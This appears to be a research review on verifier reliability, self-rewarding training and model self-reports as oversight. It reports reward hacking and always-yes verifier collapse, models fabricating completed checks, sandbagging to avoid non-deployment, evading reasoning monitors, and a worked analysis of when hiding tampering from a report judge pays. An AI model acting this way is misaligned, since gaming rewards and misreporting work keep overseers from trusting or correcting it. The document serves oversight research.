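The verifier may always accept some wrong answers, for example because it shares a firm misunderstanding with the solver. If these make up a share u of the wrong answers, m_k can't fall below u, so even unlimited checks leave

maximum reliability = p / (p + (1 − p) × u)

If half the answers are right and u is 10%, reliability can't exceed 91%, because all the checks together can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/u, which is 10 here.

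Repeated checking is limited by the share of the solver's own mistakes that every check misses. When a model verifies its own solutions, this share may be larger than a test on other models' mistakes would suggest, because the model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes.

### When extra checks do harm

Real verifiers also reject some right answers, and some right answers are more likely to be rejected than others. If T_k is the average chance that a right answer passes k checks, the odds become

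odds after k acceptances = p/(1 − p) × T_k/m_k

In a second example, Han keeps the wrong answers as before and has the verifier accept right ones 67% of the time on average. The first check raises reliability from 50% to 69%. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. If the checks were independent, it would be almost 100% by then.

The decline begins when the verifier accepts the surviving wrong answers more often than the surviving right ones. At the fifth check, it accepts 75% of the remaining right answers and 74% of the remaining wrong ones; at the sixth, it accepts 76% and 78%. Few right answers in this example are clear enough to almost always pass, while more of the wrong ones are convincing enough to do so. After twenty checks, only about 1% of the right answers and 0.6% of the wrong ones are left.

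Han writes that false rejections only add time if the solver replaces each rejected answer with a new attempt. But the new attempt has to pass the same checks, so if it is no more likely to be right than the last one, the accepted answers will contain the same share of errors. A better remedy is to stop treating a single rejection as final. With twenty verdicts, a user could accept any answer that passed at least fifteen, or count only the first five.

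### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation. The share of all verdicts that accept estimates f, and the share of answers that the verifier accepts both times estimates m_2. Then

correlation = (m_2 − f²) / (f × (1 − f))

The numerator is how much more often the verifier accepts twice than it would if its two verdicts were independent. The denominator is the largest this excess could be, which occurs when the second verdict always repeats the first. In Han's main example, the verifier accepts 153 of 1,000 wrong answers twice, compared with 90 expected under independence. The correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.3.

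Han tried this on 4,000 simulated wrong answers with a true correlation of 0.30. Two verdicts per answer gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates. On real problems, a researcher would need reference answers to identify the wrong solutions and some randomness in sampling the verdicts so that they can differ.

The correlation doesn't determine reliability after many checks. Suppose the verifier always accepts 11.4% of wrong answers and accepts each of the others 21% of the time. The average false acceptance rate is still 30% and the correlation is still 0.3, but reliability after ten checks is 90% instead of 98%.

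Finding out which case applies takes many more verdicts. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted 10% of the wrong answers and another that accepted each of those same answers with 97% probability. Repeated checking can never raise the first verifier's reliability above 91%, but it can bring the second's arbitrarily close to 100%. The two were hard to tell apart with five verdicts per answer but could be distinguished with fifty.

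Han's note is a preprint tested only on synthetic data generated from the kind of statistical model it assumes. Measurements on real verdicts are still in progress, according to the note. It also assumes that verdicts are independent once the answer is fixed. This is reasonable when one model judges an answer repeatedly from the same prompt, because each verdict is a fresh random sample, but it is less realistic for a mix of models or prompts, which may share some mistakes and not others.

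### How correlated are real verdicts?

Several papers from September 2026 measure related quantities, though none fits Han's model to a solver's own errors. The closest to repeated checking is a test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an AI agent hadn't covered all the required files, and decided whether the agent had admitted this, failed to mention it or claimed otherwise. It judged each run eight times from identical input and reached the same verdict every time on 91.1% of the runs. This measures agreement, not accuracy, but repeating the check would not have revealed an error in any of those unanimous verdicts.

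*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares different sources of a second verdict. It reports an error overlap of 0.78 between repeats of one model, 0.54 between variants from the same family and 0.32 between models from different families. This is the expected order, but the evidence is weak because the main text doesn't name the models and a measure of association in the same table shows the opposite trend, rising from 0.21 for repeats to 0.69 across families.

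Their simulation shows the effect of shared mistakes more clearly. With five verdicts that were each wrong about 36% of the time, a majority vote raised accuracy by 11 points over a single verdict if the errors were independent. The vote added nothing when four of the verdicts always copied the first.

Correlation can also arise when one verifier judges different solutions. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied the simple programs that mark answers in RLVR. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight solutions to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and the programs' errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). A standard formula converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent verdicts:

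effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For eight solutions this gives 1.7. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.66, or 1.4 effective verdicts.

The form of the answers may be one cause. If a program can't read a square root, it may reject every right solution in the group, so their average doesn't reveal the mistake. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers whose only complication was a unit or percent sign.

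However, Xin doesn't separate this from the difficulty of the problem, which is the same for all eight solutions to it. People checked only 5,556 of the nearly 200,000 solutions, and the paper doesn't explain how it identified errors in the rest. The effect on training also looks small by one measure. When Xin compared pairs of marking programs, the two programs disagreed on whether at least one solution's advantage was positive or negative in at most 0.83% of groups.

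Using several models as judges helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open models on 1,133 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better response. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes the average vote of ten judges about as precise as that of 3.5 independent ones. Because this figure describes average votes, it is only a rough guide to the value of unanimous approval.

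Shared mistakes matter most when a vote is close. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) points out that one more verdict can change the result only when the count is within one vote of changing. A verifier's accuracy on those questions therefore matters more than its overall accuracy, and several verifiers from the same source as the solver were less accurate on them. The paper doesn't claim that correlated errors cause the lower accuracy.

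### Separately written programs also fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output. Software engineers had hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other.

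The programs were very reliable individually. Across a million random inputs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

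Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. One of their programs failed 37 times because of this, and each of those times, another program with the same fault also failed. Faults found in only one program included slips such as failing to set a value.

Knight and Leveson suggest that common faults may be more likely to survive debugging and testing, much as the errors in Han's model survive early checks. Every program in their study had already passed 200 test cases. They caution that their result comes from one small problem and may not extend to others.

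In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Two or more of the 48 programs that passed the initial tests failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs were expected. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them. Programs by different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

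Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs share.

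## What happens when a model's own verdict is its reward?

A model that rewards itself can raise its reward by approving more of its own answers, without getting better at the task. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) report in *Soft-SVeRL* that this kind of training cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at following instructions from 73.9% to 55.1%. Researchers have since kept such training stable, at least in short runs, mostly by bringing back some information from outside the model.

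Methods such as RISE avoid the problem because a program uses the reference answer to check each verdict. But many tasks have no reference answer. For example, a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel", has many good responses. A stronger model could judge them, but a developer may not have one.

The solver itself is the obvious substitute, and Yuan and colleagues tried this early on in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024).

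### Two ways to earn more reward

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and v(x, y) the probability that it then approves that answer. If an approval earns 1 and a rejection 0, the expected reward is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) × v(x, y)

Both factors depend on the same weights, so the gradient has two terms:

∇J = Σ_y v(x, y) × ∇π(y | x) + Σ_y π(y | x) × ∇v(x, y)

The first sum, which can be called the solution term, makes approved answers more likely. The second, the leniency term, makes the model more likely to approve whatever it already writes.

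Take the earlier solver that is right 60% of the time, with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones:

| Change | Solver accuracy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.70 |
| Solver improves | 80% | 0.80 |
| Solver becomes perfect | 100% | 0.90 |
| Verifier approves everything | 60% | 1.00 |
| Verifier rejects every wrong answer | 60% | 0.54 |

Approving everything pays more than solving everything, and a stricter verifier lowers the reward.

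If a frozen copy of the model gives the verdicts, training can't change v, so the leniency term is zero. The solver can still learn to exploit the copy's mistakes. For 47 × 36, if the copy approves the wrong answer, 1,592, in 95% of cases and the correct answer, 1,692, in only 90%, training favours the wrong answer.

Another option keeps one set of weights but treats each verdict as a fixed number, so that only the text of the solution gets an advantage. This removes the leniency term from the update, but the update still changes the weights that produce the verdicts. Suppose training makes the model more likely to answer 1,592. If it checks answers by multiplying again, it will also get 1,592 more often when checking, and so approve that answer more often. Models already tend to accept their own errors, and this could strengthen that tendency.

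### A run that collapsed

Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B model on prompts with explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a required keyword. DeepSeek-R1 first turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. Command R7B then wrote eight responses per prompt and judged each one against every question, and the reward depended on the share of questions that passed. For example, if a prompt asked for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response with three bullet points about Paris that used the word would pass two of three questions.

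A program can check these particular requirements. The researchers did not use the program in training, but used it to measure real accuracy on IFEval, a test with 541 prompts.

In a run with no safeguards, accuracy fell by 19 points over 400 steps while the measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues attribute this to always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves every answer. They say the run optimised the solver and verifier jointly on the verifier's own signal, so the leniency term probably acted directly.

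However, leniency alone doesn't explain why the solver got worse, because once the verifier approves everything in all eight responses, every advantage is zero and GRPO stops changing the solver. The solver probably got worse before then, perhaps while the verifier still approved some bad responses more readily than good ones. Training the verifier may also have harmed the solver through their shared weights. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

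### What stabilised the training

The researchers made four changes:

- The model judged each checklist question several times, and the question passed if at least 75% of the verdicts were "yes". With three verdicts all must agree, and with eight at least six.
- The model also trained as a verifier on labelled examples, each with a prompt, a response, a checklist question and the known right verdict.
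- It practised on its own recent responses too (replay). Questions with at least 75% "yes" verdicts became positive examples and those with at most 37.5% became negative ones.
- A penalty made "yes" less likely on questions that had received at least one "yes" in a response that failed the checklist as a whole.

The combined objective is

J = J_solve + λ_v × J_verify − λ_p × J_penalty

where λ_v and λ_p set the weights of the verifier training and the penalty.

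The penalty can discourage correct approvals as well as wrong ones. If the Paris response fails only because of the word "travel", the penalty still applies to the two approvals that were right. This may be why a large weight did worse than a small one. The penalty also can't correct a verifier that has collapsed completely, because such a verifier passes every response and leaves nothing to penalise. Replay has the same weakness, since the model supplies the labels. Only the labelled examples would still push a fully collapsed verifier towards "no".

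With labelled examples, three verdicts per question and a penalty weight of 0.5, the model reached 74.8%. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raised this to 75.6%, adding replay raised it to 76.3%, and increasing the verdicts to eight raised it to 77.0%. Each gain amounts to only about four or five of the 541 prompts. Dash and colleagues don't discuss a run without the penalty, so it isn't clear how much the penalty contributes.

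The runs also differ in length:

| Source of the verdicts | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no safeguards | – | – | 55.1% | – |
| The model itself, all four changes | 77.0% | – | – | – |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | – | 73.8% | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 82.4% | – | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.0% | – | 85.0% |
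| The checking program | – | 87.2% | – | 88.9% |

The stabilised run was a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it is weak evidence that the changes prevent collapse rather than merely delay it. It also gained 3 points, while the run rewarded by GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts gained 8.5 in twice as many steps.

The frozen copy is the most informative comparison. It removed the leniency term and accuracy held steady, but the model learned nothing useful because the untrained verdicts were too poor a guide. The gain in the stabilised run therefore probably depends heavily on the labelled examples. A frozen verifier trained on the same examples would show whether sharing weights adds anything, but it would have to judge each question as many times as the stabilised run did, whereas the frozen copy judged each question only once.

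Using a checklist also helps a weak verifier. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole responses, it accepted 48% of the good ones and 34% of the bad ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of those that were met and 28% of those that were not. Training with its checklist verdicts gave 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for one verdict per response. With GPT-OSS-120B, one verdict per response worked slightly better.

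### Majority votes as the reward

A model can also reward itself without giving a verdict. It answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using 32 solutions per problem.

Rewarding a model with its own verdict at first worked about as well as training on reference answers. On two of three training sets, the peak scores roughly matched. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200 the model answered every question with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, because giving the same answer to everything guarantees perfect agreement. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

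Rewarding agreement favours whichever answer the model already gives most often. Suppose that in eight attempts the model gives the wrong answer, 1,592, five times and the right answer, 1,692, three times. Each wrong solution gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each right one about −1.29, so the next vote will probably favour the wrong answer even more. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that this kind of reward drives the most likely answer's probability to 1, whether or not that answer is right. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), the right answer can vanish from the samples early in training, and then even a good verifier has no right answer to select.

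Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with reference answers for 1% of the DAPO problems.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. Training was much more stable and about as effective.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model didn't collapse in three passes, even when the researchers chose the problems by how often the answers agreed, which requires no reference answers.

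The last result may be partly due to a lack of training signal. The average reward quickly settled at about 0.9, so most groups provided little to learn from. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the current model. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), one version compares answers across related questions, and another uses a slowly updated teacher.

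*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that long training with majority votes or the model's own confidence as the reward eventually led to collapse in every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That model stayed stable with majority votes on MATH, but not with confidence.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Majority votes can work as rewards even though they are often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They find that a question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions in the batch contribute the rest. The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors add up across the batch.

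If 100 errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about 10 times as large as one of them. A useful signal that points the same way on all 100 questions grows 100 times. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's solutions and comparing the expected update with the one from reference answers. They used the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

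| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, the same share flipped by response length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, more flipped by response length | 31% | −0.13 |

(The estimate can slightly exceed 1 through sampling error.) Random errors left the direction intact, while errors that followed a rule ruined it.

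Wilson and colleagues' account suggests why rewards from a model's own verdicts are riskier, though they didn't test such rewards. A verifier that is too lenient towards, say, confident-sounding solutions makes the same kind of error on every question, so a larger batch won't average it out.

The two kinds of training also aren't equivalent, despite the agreement between their updates. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote rewards had raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, and reference answers had raised it to 84.5%, measured by a vote over 64 solutions. The paper also disagrees with Shafayat and colleagues about fixed labels. It found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the correct update. Both results could be true, because the paper measured gradients while Shafayat and colleagues measured test scores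 in longer runs.

### Letting votes and verdicts correct each other

*CoVerRL*, from March 2026, uses majority votes to train the verifier and the verifier to screen the votes. The same weights do both jobs, with no reference answers:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. It judges up to eight of the solutions that gave this answer. If at most half of the verdicts are approvals, the problem is dropped.
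3. For the remaining problems, a solution earns reward if it matches the provisional label.
4. Verdicts on the majority's solutions earn reward for "correct". An equal number of verdicts on a solution with the rarest answer earn reward for "wrong".
5. After each rejection, the model writes six revisions, which earn reward if they match the provisional label.

Approving a solution does not in itself earn reward, which removes the leniency term. A verifier that approved everything would match only half of the labels.

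The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, after the model has had a chance to revise answers it rejects:

| Model | Before training | Majority votes only | *CoVerRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.1% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.0% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 41.1% | 45.8% |

First answers also improved, by 2.7 to 3.8 points over majority votes alone. On MATH500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, above the 76.8% it would score by approving every answer. On AIME 2024, only 58.8% of its verdicts were correct, while rejecting every answer would have scored about 85%.

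Cleaner labels seem to explain less than half of the gain, and training in judging and revising probably mattered more. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, removing the filter lowered the average from 38.7% to 36.8%, while leaving the verifier untrained lowered it to 33.5%, almost the same as with majority votes alone.

*CoVerRL* also used a higher cap on upward updates than the majority-vote baseline. With the baseline's cap, it averaged 34.7%, which would leave less than a third of its advantage over the baseline. But majority-vote training collapsed with the higher cap, so being able to use the higher cap may be a benefit of the method.

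The verifier can also collapse in the opposite direction, learning to reject nearly everything. This happened to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the researchers combined majority votes with PAG's procedure of judging and then revising, and the model's final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. They attribute this to an imbalance between right and wrong examples, though this version also used PPO instead of GRPO.

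### When the majority is wrong

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions give 1,592, eight give 1,962 and four give the right answer, 1,692. If the verifier rejects 1,592, *CoVerRL* drops the problem. This avoids reinforcing the mistake, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

If the verifier approves the wrong answer, 1,592, training makes the solver more likely to give that answer and the verifier more likely to approve it. The verifier also learns to reject the correct answer, 1,692, because it is the rarest.

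The filter still lets many wrong majority answers through. By the end of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's training, it discarded nearly half of the wrong answers, up from 22%, and about 5% of the right ones. If 75% of majority answers are right, discarding at those rates raises the share to about 85% among the remaining problems. Some of the reported rise in label accuracy, from 75% to 88%, therefore comes from leaving problems out.

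Training on other problems can correct a model's wrong majority answer. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, Wilson and colleagues found 66 on which Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on different problems, the most common answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Such training is less likely to correct a misunderstanding that affects many problems at once, because those errors reinforce one another.

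### What the stable methods still take from outside

| Method | Stable for | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts with all four changes, Dash and colleagues | 100 steps | Labelled verdicts, and checklists from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Verdicts from GPT-OSS, Dash and colleagues | 500 steps | The verdicts, and checklists from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Majority votes with early stopping, Shafayat and colleagues | 400 to 600 steps on DAPO | Reference answers for 1% of the problems |
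| Majority votes on easy problems, Shafayat and colleagues | Three passes | Reference answers, or none if agreement selects the problems |
| *CoVerRL* | Two passes over MATH | No reference answers |

Fixed votes from the original model need no reference answers either. But every method based on votes needs problems with short answers that a program can match, so none works for the Paris request. Dash and colleagues' method works for tasks like that one, but it relies on labelled verdicts and a stronger model's checklists. When they replaced DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the starting model's own and kept GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, accuracy after 200 steps was 75.1% instead of 82.4%.

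## Can a model's report on its own work serve as oversight?

OpenAI has trained a model to report shortcuts that its answers hide, and in the company's own tests it usually did so. Such reports are less reliable for mistakes the model fails to detect and for faults that the judge used in training would miss.

Oversight here means that people keep track of what a model does and catch its faults. For that they need to know how the model got an answer as well as whether the answer is right. A model's report can leave out three kinds of fault:

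- **An unseen error.** The model reads "a third fewer than 60" as 20 when it solves the problem, and reads it the same way when it checks.
- **An unreported doubt.** The model answers 1,592 to 47 × 36 with full confidence, although a probe of its activations would show that the answer is doubtful.
- **A known shortcut.** A user asks for the product and a check by a second method. The model writes "1,692, checked by a second method" without having done the check. "Known" means only that the model's reasoning or activations contain the information.

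Correctness labels, like those in RISE, help with unseen errors and unreported doubts, though perhaps least with the model's firmest misunderstandings. They don't help with the known shortcut. Since 1,692 is correct, a program that compares it with the reference answer gives the full reward even though the claim about the check is false. If the reward is also higher for answers that look thorough, the false claim increases it. Whether the model admits the shortcut therefore depends on what training rewards it for saying.

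### Naming the flaw

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI measured this gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned five models of different sizes, training each one jointly to summarise one aspect of a text, rate whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw.

For each question, the researchers took two answers from a model and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how valid and severe each criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the milder criticism. If the ratings pick better answers than the criticisms do, the model has information that its criticisms leave out. For example, if the model answers 1,592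 when the hundreds digit should be 6, a rating only has to indicate an error, while a useful criticism has to identify the wrong digit and correct it.

The ratings picked better answers than the criticisms did on summaries and 3SAT puzzles, but worse ones on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, but the gap between ratings and criticisms stayed about the same at every size.

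Comparing the ratings with the criticisms isn't entirely fair to either. A rating can draw on clues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style that human reviewers tended to mark down. A person checked the criticisms, so a lucky guess at a flaw counted as much as a real discovery. The models had also learned only by imitating examples, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 has since rewarded a model directly for naming real flaws.

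Even incomplete criticisms helped human reviewers. Reviewers found something to criticise in 78% of the best model's summaries when they saw the model's own criticisms, compared with 54% without help. The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

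OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model admit known shortcuts. The team trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer.
2. A new message asks the model for a report on that answer, which OpenAI calls a confession.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that applied, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
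4. A second model judges whether the report is complete and accurate. This reward trains only the report.

Because the two rewards are separate, admitting a fault can't lower the reward for the answer. It also can't raise that reward, which avoids the incentive for deliberate mistakes that a shared reward can create.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model writes that exact counts are hard and that it should approximate. It then labels the sentences in its answer "(12)" and "(18)" as if the counts were exact. In its report, the model writes that it failed to follow this instruction.

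OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including cheating on tests, breaking instructions and making up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI describes it, this figure is a share of all responses, so the share of faults that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model would have left 11% of its faults out of its reports if it misbehaved in 40% of its responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%.

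Another experiment used a weaker model to judge both answers and reports on tasks with word counts. The solver learned to fool this judge, so its answers scored better while their true accuracy fell. Meanwhile, its reports became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the team, says the reports were also mostly accurate when the answer had followed the instructions. The solver therefore hadn't just learned to confess to everything.

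### Which faults the model left out

OpenAI found that almost all the missed faults came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That would make them unseen errors, which a reward for honesty isn't designed to fix. But this explanation is hard to confirm from the reports alone, because a well-hidden shortcut and an unnoticed mistake can produce the same report.

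The follow-up compared the model's reports before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, before training it often reported being unsure whether it had. After training, it was much more likely to name an instruction it had broken. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference to its reports.

Reports got worse on one test, where the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. The motive matters more to an overseer, since a wrong answer could also be an honest mistake.

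The fixed format may also limit what a model reports. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might honestly answer every question it is asked but not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

### When admitting a fault pays

The judge of the reports can be fooled, so it isn't obvious why the model doesn't learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick that exploits the tests works 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. For the report, the choice is different. Let d be the chance that the judge accepts a false denial, and h the chance that it accepts an honest admission. Honesty earns more when

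h > d

An admission probably works more often than a denial, even if a denial works half the time, because the model can point to the exact line of code that cheats the test. The judge then only has to confirm one fault, which is much easier than searching the whole answer. In the word-count experiment, a judge that is bad at counting the words in a whole letter may still be able to check the one sentence identified in the report.

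By the same inequality, a model sometimes does better by being dishonest. In the online discussion of Barak and colleagues' post, one commenter describes subtle tampering that the judge would notice only 0.1% of the time. If the model explains what it did, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking the report down. Then d is 99.9% and h is 95%, so the model does better to admit a few minor faults and leave out the tampering.

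Barak and colleagues reply that they are exploring a heavy penalty for omissions, and judges that use more computing than the model they assess. On the commenter's numbers, the penalty would have to be very heavy. If an accepted report earns 1, a rejected one earns 0 and a discovered omission costs P, then honesty pays when

0.95 > 0.999 − 0.001 × P

which requires P to be more than 49. A stronger judge changes the numbers much faster. If it notices the tampering 10% of the time, honesty pays without any penalty.

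### Does the model have inside information?

The main argument for self-report is that the model has information no outsider has. Barak and colleagues note that a model writing a report can draw on the activations behind its original answer, including reasoning it never put into words. A report also takes little extra compute, since it only adds some text after the answer. Rewarding it doesn't require correctness labels, so developers can train it on ordinary tasks as well as special honesty tests.

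But whatever caused the fault may also affect the report. For example, a model that misreads a question will probably report that it followed the instructions. Writing the report in the same conversation may make this worse, given the blind spot that Tsui measured.

Training also might not teach the model to use its inside information. A model can earn the reward by reporting what it did, or by predicting what a human reviewer would conclude from reading the answer. Both methods earn the same reward when the reviewer would notice a fault in the answer, but prediction can earn more when the reviewer would miss it, because an honest report might confuse the judge. Training would then push the model towards reports that contain only what an outsider could have found.

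Another commenter replies that training mostly strengthens habits a model already has, so a strong habit of honest reporting could survive some wrong rewards. This is plausible if the wrong rewards are random. But here they would all favour the reviewer's view, so they wouldn't average out the way the random errors did in Wilson and colleagues' test.

An experiment could help settle the question by having the model report on its own work and on another model's, with the full reasoning visible in both cases. If its reports on its own work were no more accurate than its reports on the other model's, the inside information would add little. Barak and colleagues said in January 2026 that they hoped to study this.

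Researchers have compared a model's reports on broken instructions with its written reasoning. They gave a monitor (a second model that looks for particular behaviour) the reasoning, the report or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with the report than with the reasoning, though the report sometimes improved the results. Some of the tests looked for the influence of a hint or a bias, which this kind of report isn't designed to reveal.

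### What system cards said in 2026

Recent system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety, offer mixed evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5, which is far larger than most of the models in the experiments on verification, did not report these doubts. It was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often.

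In interviews about its situation, Opus 5 often said that it can't introspect reliably. That claim is itself a self-report, so it is weak evidence about how well the model introspects.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 includes examples of the model falling short of a human researcher. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that most of them involve the model fabricating, failing to follow instructions, ignoring corrections or skipping an easy check. A reader can't tell from the finished answer that a check was skipped.

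Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) says the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

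This makes a separate report more useful if it stays honest when the reasoning doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 experiments partly support this, because reports still worked when the model answered without any written reasoning. But a commenter on the confessions post argues that a model that can keep a fault out of its reasoning might also keep it out of its report. Barak and colleagues answer that training could make honest reporting a reflex, though they accept that a model might then try to get around the reflex by writing misleading material into its own context beforehand.

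None of these findings about Opus 5 or Astra measures how often a model discloses a fault when asked for a report. The test of overclaiming by AI agents described earlier comes closer, because it compares what an agent reports covering with the files it read. OpenAI's updated *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

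### Checking a sample of reports

Outside checks can make reports more useful without anyone inspecting every answer. An admitted fault is usually easy to confirm because auditors know where to look. A clean report, meaning one with no admitted faults, takes as much work to confirm as the answer itself, so auditors learn most by thoroughly examining a random sample of clean reports. If they examine 300 and find no omissions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of clean reports omit a fault the auditors could detect.

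Audits during training also change which behavior earns the most reward. In the commenter's example of subtle tampering, suppose auditors study a random share of answers closely enough to find any tampering and confirm any honest admission. Once they study about 5% of answers, hiding the tampering no longer earns more reward on average than admitting it. If a discovered omission also carries a penalty of nine times the reward for an accepted report, studying 0.4% is enough.

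These numbers depend on the auditors finding the fault. For faults that are very hard to find, a commenter suggests building tasks with a subtle way to cheat that the developers know in advance, and rewarding the model for reporting it. The developers can then score the report accurately even if no judge would have spotted the cheating. The remaining risk is that the model recognises these tasks and is honest only on them.

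Auditors can also share the model's blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the card for drawing its evaluators largely from the same model family, since their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Asking the model for a second report on what the first left out has the same limit as other repeated checks.

Reports can be useful even when incomplete. If a model admits that it passed a test by exploiting a bug, the developers can fix the test, which also removes the reward for every other attempt that used the same bug without admitting it.
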